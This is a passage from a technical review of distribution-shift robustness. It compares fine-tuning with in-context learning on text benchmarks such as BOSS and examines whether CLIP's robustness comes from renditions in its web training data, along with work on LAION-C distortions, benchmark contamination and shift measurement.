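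| Last layer first, then all layers | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA corrections | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |

Training the last layer before the others raised the OOD average by only 0.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 9.6 points in the vision experiments. Scores on single datasets typically varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the 0.7-point gain may be due to chance.

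Training only the last layer gave the worst OOD accuracy here, whereas in vision it beat full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues' vision result requires good pretrained features, which could explain the difference. In their experiments, training only the last layer was nearly as accurate on familiar images as full fine-tuning. With RoBERTa, it was 5.6 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar reviews, and on RTE, a small NLI dataset, it scored 57.7% against 74.7%. RoBERTa learned its features by filling in hidden words, and a simple last layer apparently cannot predict the answers to these tasks from those features.

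When the last layer was trained first, the features of the Amazon reviews moved only about 12% as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato attribute this partly to the large weights in the trained last layer, which turn a small change in the features into a large change in the output. The second stage also used a tenth of the usual learning rate, which would limit the movement by itself. But keeping the pretrained features nearly intact barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar text.

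### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

Question-answering models show a pattern like CLIP's. Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot models and models given worked examples in the prompt lay well above the trend of fully fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning gradually removed this advantage. As the number of SQuAD examples used for fine-tuning rose from 16 to 1,024, the larger GPT models improved on SQuAD, but their average effective robustness fell.

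The form of fine-tuning also mattered. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer, while prompt-based fine-tuning trains the model to write the answer as text, without a new layer. With few training examples, prompt-based models were more robust. Kumar and colleagues' theory would predict this, because there is no randomly initialized layer to distort the features, but nobody measured the features in these experiments.

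However, higher effective robustness did not mean better answers. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model with in-context examples, and about the same on the other datasets. Choosing the fine-tuned model would therefore not lower the average score, even on unfamiliar text.

Some of the prompted models' apparent robustness could also come from badly formatted answers. A fine-tuned model on the ordinary trend might score 90 on SQuAD and 60 elsewhere. A second model might understand the passages equally well but lose a tenth of its score on every dataset because it adds unnecessary words, so it gets 81 and 54. If the trend has a slope of one on the logit scale, a model with 81 on SQuAD should score about 42 elsewhere. The second model is 12 points above that, so it seems more robust even though it scores lower than the first on every dataset.

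Liu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in NLI and sentiment analysis. They fine-tuned BERT Base in the standard way and with prompts that turn each task into filling in a blank. At equal ID accuracy, the prompt-based models were more robust on average, but only when training data were scarce. The advantage had nearly disappeared by about 1,000 training examples in NLI and 130 in sentiment analysis. When models were trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the dataset based on photo captions, the prompt-based ones were no more robust than the standard ones, even with few examples.

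They also tested BERT Base and a much larger GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, without any fine-tuning. These zero-shot models lay on or below the trend of the models with prompt-based fine-tuning, which suggests that avoiding a dataset's quirks by not fine-tuning on it isn't enough to make a model robust.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Awadalla and colleagues compare zero-shot models with standard fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues' statement concerns prompt-based fine-tuning, which is more robust than standard fine-tuning when data are scarce. A zero-shot model could fall below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning and still be above the trend for standard fine-tuning. The tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues left question answering out of this comparison because prompt-based fine-tuning of models like BERT doesn't suit that task, and they did not test in-context learning.

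Comparisons of adaptation methods often change the model as well as the method. In question answering, for example, the largest model was given examples in its prompt but was not fine-tuned. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning and prompting with examples on the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same number of examples. They found that fine-tuned models can generalize well to difficult test sets from outside the training domain. Earlier reports of poor generalization may therefore be due more to unequal comparisons than to fine-tuning itself. But the study used few examples, so fine-tuning on a large dataset could still reduce effective robustness.

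A more recent paper, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For most of the models tested, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings from the language being taught. The two methods performed almost equally on languages increasingly different from it. The question-answering results followed the same pattern.

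Stacey and colleagues found large out-of-distribution losses after fine-tuning on natural language inference, so it would be risky to expect equal performance on every natural-language task. A developer who fine-tunes a capable language model should keep the original and compare both on text from other sources.

### GPT-3.5 against small fine-tuned models

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare small fine-tuned models with larger language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 received worked examples from the ID dataset in its prompt. For each task, the table shows scores on the ID dataset and average scores over the three OOD datasets.

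| Task | Small model, ID | GPT-3.5, ID | Small model, OOD | GPT-3.5, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 87.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 55.1 |

The small models are fine-tuned versions of T5, except in named entity recognition, which uses fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The preprint describes the T5 model as the base version in one place, but it is probably T5-large, because its sentiment scores are identical to those listed for T5-large.

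The results of Yuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that developers should prefer large language models with in-context examples for unfamiliar data. GPT-3.5 had a higher average than the small model in four of the five tasks, but beat it on only 7 of the 15 OOD datasets. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, beat the small model on 9.

The averages also hide large differences within a task. On DynaSent, GPT-3.5 scored 77.18 and the small model 47.38. On NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles, GPT-3.5 scored 50.37 and the small model 63.77. GPT-3.5's higher average in question answering comes entirely from SearchQA, the quiz-show dataset, where it scored 64.1 and the small model 37.5.

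Part of the deficit on NewsQA seems to come from differences in style. GPT-3.5 scored 50.37 on NewsQA with worked examples from SQuAD and 56.63 with examples from NewsQA itself. Yuan and colleagues suggest that examples from NewsQA show what kind of questions and answers the dataset contains. In most other tasks, examples from the out-of-distribution dataset helped no more than examples from the in-distribution one.

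A high score on AdvCivil, the set of altered comments, is very weak evidence of skill on its own, because a model can apparently get one by calling nearly every comment toxic. GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% on AdvCivil, compared with 50.7% for the small model. But T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, scored 80.9% without any examples and only 10.6% on ordinary comments.

The choice of test sets also favours GPT-3.5. The datasets in BOSS were chosen partly because they were hard for T5-large, which is probably the small model in most rows of the table. T5-large scored between 89% and 96% on three sets of reviews that BOSS leaves out, so GPT-3.5 would have had little room to do better on them. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the datasets in pretraining, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

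The comparison between GPT-3.5, which wasn't fine-tuned, and the fine-tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation method. T5-3B, a larger T5 model, is the only model in the study that was tested both after fine-tuning on full datasets and with in-context examples. It scored higher after fine-tuning on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets, including DynaSent, where it scored 51.1 after fine-tuning and 33.6 with examples in the prompt. T5-3B is poor at following prompts, so this isn't a fair test of in-context learning in general. But it suggests that GPT-3.5's advantage came from what the model had already learned, and not from the absence of fine-tuning.

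### Methods meant to add robustness

FreeLB and RXF are also fine-tuning methods meant to make text models more robust. Both disturb the vectors that represent words during training. FreeLB uses disturbances that increase the model's errors, while RXF penalizes changes in the model's output caused by the disturbances. In Awadalla and colleagues' experiments, neither method moved question-answering models noticeably above the usual trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance.

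The same was true of methods that train only a small number of weights. Besides LoRA, these included adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the input. Models trained with these methods were neither more nor less robust than fully fine-tuned ones, even though leaving the pretrained weights alone might seem safer. LoRA's lead in Tomihari and Sato's sentiment experiment is weak evidence to the contrary, since it averaged only 1.9 points and didn't appear when they trained the last layer first.

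Yuan and colleagues tested FreeLB and four other methods on BOSS. FreeLB was the most successful, but it improved only 9 of the 15 OOD scores, and its average gain across all 15 was 0.9 points. Its largest gain was on AdvCivil, from 57.5% to 63.6%. A gain there is plausible because AdvCivil consists of attacks and FreeLB is a form of adversarial training. However, the same standard model scores 57.5% on AdvCivil in one of the paper's tables and 50.7% in another, so a gain of 6 points could easily be noise.

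Data augmentation did more harm than good in NLI. The method, EDA, makes extra training examples by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 65.6% on familiar pairs and from 63.3% to 46.4% on WANLI, one of the unfamiliar datasets. Deleting a word such as "not" can change whether one sentence follows from another, so some of the new examples probably had wrong labels. In sentiment analysis, where a single changed word matters less often, EDA lowered two of the three OOD scores by 1 to 2 points and raised the other by less than 1.

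As in Taori and colleagues' vision experiments, most of these treatments did little under natural shifts.

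## Are web-trained models generalizing, or have they already seen the test distribution?

A test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a model's training data. Drawings and paintings are OOD for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly seen many of them. If it does well on drawings, it may be using what it learned from other drawings instead of generalizing from photographs. Vision researchers have tested this by removing images from the training data, and found that CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends heavily on the drawings it trained on. The same test is rarely possible for the leading language models, because their developers keep the pretraining data secret.

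### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first looked for copies of the test images. LAION's 400 million image-text pairs contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. These duplicates are too few to explain CLIP's lead, but a training image can help without being a copy.

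Researchers measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their CLIP vectors, which is 1 for identical images. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized 35% of test drawings whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of drawings with a near-identical training image. This doesn't prove that the similar images helped, because an unusual drawing could be both rare on the web and hard to recognize.

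To find out, they removed similar images and retrained the model. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between test image t and training image x. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set,

m(t) = max s(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x,

and removed every LAION image with s(t, x) > m(t). If ImageNet's closest match to a drawing of a banana has a similarity of 0.6, for example, a LAION image at 0.7 has to go and one at 0.55 can stay. Afterwards, LAION contains nothing closer to the test drawings than ImageNet does. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on about 200 million images, including ImageNet's.

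| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by only 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the drawings, 30 points less than this CLIP model, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

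However, the procedure left most other drawings in the training data. A model trained on drawings of cats and photographs of dogs may easily recognize a drawing of a dog. The researchers pointed this out, but considered it too difficult at the time to decide which images belong to a domain such as "sketches".

### Removing every drawing

A year later, several of the same researchers managed to separate LAION's natural images from its renditions. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on most of these labels to sort other LAION images, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected as natural or as renditions were classified correctly. The 2023 study had removed the images close to any of the six test sets, but at least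 6.4% of the remaining LAION images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before the removal.

They then trained CLIP models with and without renditions in the training data, using 57 million images for each model. They also cleaned the test sets, because some that were supposed to contain only renditions included ordinary photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
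|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model recognized fewer than half as many renditions when its training data contained none. Removing ambiguous images cannot explain the drop, because the training set in the second row has none either. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs is unlikely to make up for the missing renditions.

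These results are compatible with the earlier ones. CLIP needs drawings in its training data to do well on test drawings, but they don't have to be near copies. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, and these results show more specifically that, for renditions, the most important factor is whether the data include renditions.

The models still generalize to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The models must have learned something from photographs that also applies to drawings.

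CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar photographs needs a separate explanation. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the remade ImageNet test set, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. The web may contain more unusual viewpoints and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does. Removing the images closest to ObjectNet and ImageNet-A in the 2023 study barely changed accuracy on either, but neither study removed all photographs with unusual viewpoints or cluttered rooms.

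### New distortions for web-trained models

Web-trained models may also have already seen the kinds of corruption used to test them. Blur, noise and JPEG damage are rare in ImageNet's training photographs but common on the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found examples in LAION. Strong models' scores on ImageNet-C, which tests these corruptions, have also levelled off. A high score on ImageNet-C could mean that a model copes with unfamiliar corruptions, or that it trained on many images with similar ones.

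They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-G is a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
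|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitch | Shifts parts of the image and its colours sideways | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
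| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G has the highest average score, well above the best human score. Li and colleagues see this as a change from a few years earlier, when people were far better than models at recognizing distorted images. The comparison is a little unfair to people, though, because they saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to answer. Each of the 19 participants also saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score comes from a small group.

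Most of EVA-G's lead comes from checkerboards, shapes and stickers. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on whatever background is still visible, which would be a shortcut, like recognizing a boat by the water around it.

Models and people also make different mistakes. The researchers measured this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

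where pₒ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so agreement on 70% of images gives a κ of about 0.38. The values for real models reached at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images.

There is good evidence that LAION-C differs more from the training data of web-trained models than ImageNet-C does, but no proof that those models have never seen images like it. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40. Models also score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the highest distortion levels so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

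Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify them. The experiment also shows how much training on the test distortions can raise a robustness score.

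Web-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee better results on these distortions. Two mid-sized vision transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, about 85.5%. The one pretrained on 2 billion LAION images scored 36.4% on LAION-C, and the one pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images scored 47.1%. The LAION-pretrained model also used larger patches, which could account for some of the difference. The study's models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best models.

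### How different are the datasets in text?

For text, Yuan and colleagues measured the similarity between datasets when they built the BOSS benchmark. They used a language model to turn each text into a vector, averaged the vectors in each dataset, and took the cosine similarity between the averages, multiplied by 100. SST (short film reviews) and IMDb (long ones), a standard ID and OOD pair, scored 84.62. Only two other pairs of sentiment datasets scored higher.

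The table compares each dataset's similarity to the Amazon reviews with the accuracy of the T5-large model trained on those reviews.

| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.94 |
| DSC (product reviews) | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to be hard) | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | 36.67 | 92.69 |
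| SST | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.74 | 49.90 |

The two highest scores, on DSC and IMDb, aren't fully comparable with the rest because those datasets have only positive and negative reviews, while the others also have a neutral class.

The similarity score predicts difficulty poorly. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet the model's accuracy was 45 points lower on DynaSent than on IMDb. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 88.99, the highest of any pair, but the model scored 47% on DynaSent and 89% on Yelp. Across the six unfamiliar test sets, the correlation between similarity and accuracy is only about 0.4.

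An average vector mostly captures what the texts are about. It can miss differences in length and style, or that the sentences were chosen to be difficult. The shift between SST and IMDb can also be hard for some models. An LSTM in Hendrycks and colleagues' study lost 26 points between long and short film reviews. A high similarity score is a reason to check an OOD test set more closely, but not enough to dismiss it.

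These comparisons also cover only the fine-tuning data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have seen some of BOSS's test sets in pretraining, and comparing Amazon with DynaSent can't show whether it did.

### Looking for leaked test data

If the test questions were in the pretraining data, a model may simply remember the answers. Outsiders have tried to detect this from a model's behaviour, with limited success. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open vision-language models on popular benchmarks, then tested whether the contamination could be detected. Existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results. A better sign of contamination was that the models did badly when the researchers changed the meaning of the test examples in a controlled way.

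Contamination tests can also give false alarms. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether four models respond differently to the published order of the examples in three benchmarks, which a model may have learned if it trained on the benchmark file. Two of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a significant result. But the paper attributed a signal on PathVQA to the way its questions are grouped by microscope slide. On SLAKE, it found no exact duplicates of test images, only training images that closely resembled them and probably came from similar sources.

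Finding every leaked test question would not fully settle whether a web-trained model is generalizing, because the experiments with CLIP show that a model can benefit greatly from training on the same kind of data as the test set without seeing any test example.

### Measuring a shift without the pretraining data

Three projects from 2026 try to study distribution shift even though the pretraining data are unknown. Seegmiller and Preum compared the prompts used for fine-tuning with prompts from later periods, other user groups and other regions. One of their measures, MAUVE, is close to 1 if two collections of text are practically indistinguishable and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. Random samples of prompts scored 0.96, while the average score was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions.

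Over time, prompts became less similar to the fine-tuning data, and the models lost more comparisons with models tuned on newer prompts. But the size of a shift, as measured by MAUVE, doesn't predict the losses across different kinds of shift. Models lost about as often when the shift was between user groups as when it was between regions, although the shift between regions was far larger by this measure.

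Seegmiller and Preum also measured how unlikely the new prompts were under the fine-tuned model, and the shifted prompts scored about the same as random samples. They suspect that pretraining had already made all kinds of prompts familiar. If so, the study measures how much it helps to fine-tune on the right users' prompts, and does not show how a model handles prompts unlike anything in pretraining.

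*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) starts from a common way to estimate accuracy on new, unlabeled data, which is to reweight the results on old data. Suppose 90% of the old problems are easy, with an error rate of 10%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 50%. If half of the new problems are hard, reweighting gives an expected error rate of 30%. This works only if the new hard problems resemble the old ones in every way that affects the error rate. The vectors that represent the texts may not capture some differences, and others, such as who wrote the texts, may not appear in the texts at all.

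Lin and colleagues allow for such differences with a worst case:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

σ measures how badly the visible features predict the model's loss on each example, and ν grows as the reweighting becomes more uneven. C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing information would help predict the loss and the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are related. In the example, σ is about 0.33 and ν about 1.67. If the product of C_Y, C_D and ρ is 0.2, the worst-case error rate is about 41%, and if it is 0.5, about 57%.

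They tried this on GPT-4.1, a now outdated OpenAI model, using competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The usual reweighting was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic and not just its numbers. But users can't determine the strength of the missing information from the data alone, so they have to assume a value or fit one to labelled examples from the new data, in which case the true accuracy is already known. The method also requires that every new text could have occurred in the old data, so it offers no guarantee for entirely new kinds of text. And since GPT-4.1 had probably trained on the original problems, some of its drop in accuracy may come from memorized answers that no longer applied.

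*OODBench* looks for unfamiliar examples among ordinary photographs and street scenes. It selects objects that appear in an image but that one or both of two older vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, match poorly with it, often because the object is in the background or has an unusual form. It then asks ten newer models whether the object is there, a question on which guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was right on 92.0% of ordinary examples, 73.4% of examples that one older model matched poorly, and 65.1% of examples that both matched poorly.

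This shows that current tests can miss serious weaknesses with common objects, but it doesn't show that distribution shift causes them. Some of the photographs come from COCO, which the paper lists as a dataset that such models often use. A small object at the edge of a familiar kind of photograph may just be a hard in-distribution example. For closed models, the paper's evidence that the data are OOD is partly the drop in accuracy, but any set of harder questions would also lower accuracy. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the hardest group from 63.5% to 73.5%, so at least some of its errors didn't come from a lack of suitable training data.

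### Wide coverage and truly new inputs

For many users, it doesn't matter whether a model generalizes to drawings or has trained on them. Somebody who needs to sort clip art should choose the model that does it best, and a model trained on most of the kinds of images its users will send it is robust in practice. Adding drawings to the training data also does little harm to accuracy on photographs. Replacing 13 million photographs in CLIP's training data with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on photographs by less than a point.

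A high score on familiar material is weak evidence that a model will do well on images from a new medical scanner or on a kind of document that didn't exist when it was trained. Removing a whole domain from the training data gives much better evidence, because researchers then know what the model has not seen. When the training data are secret, the best substitute is a private test written after the model's release. A lower score on the new test could still mean that its questions are harder, so people should take the new test too, as they did in Miller and colleagues' study of SQuAD.
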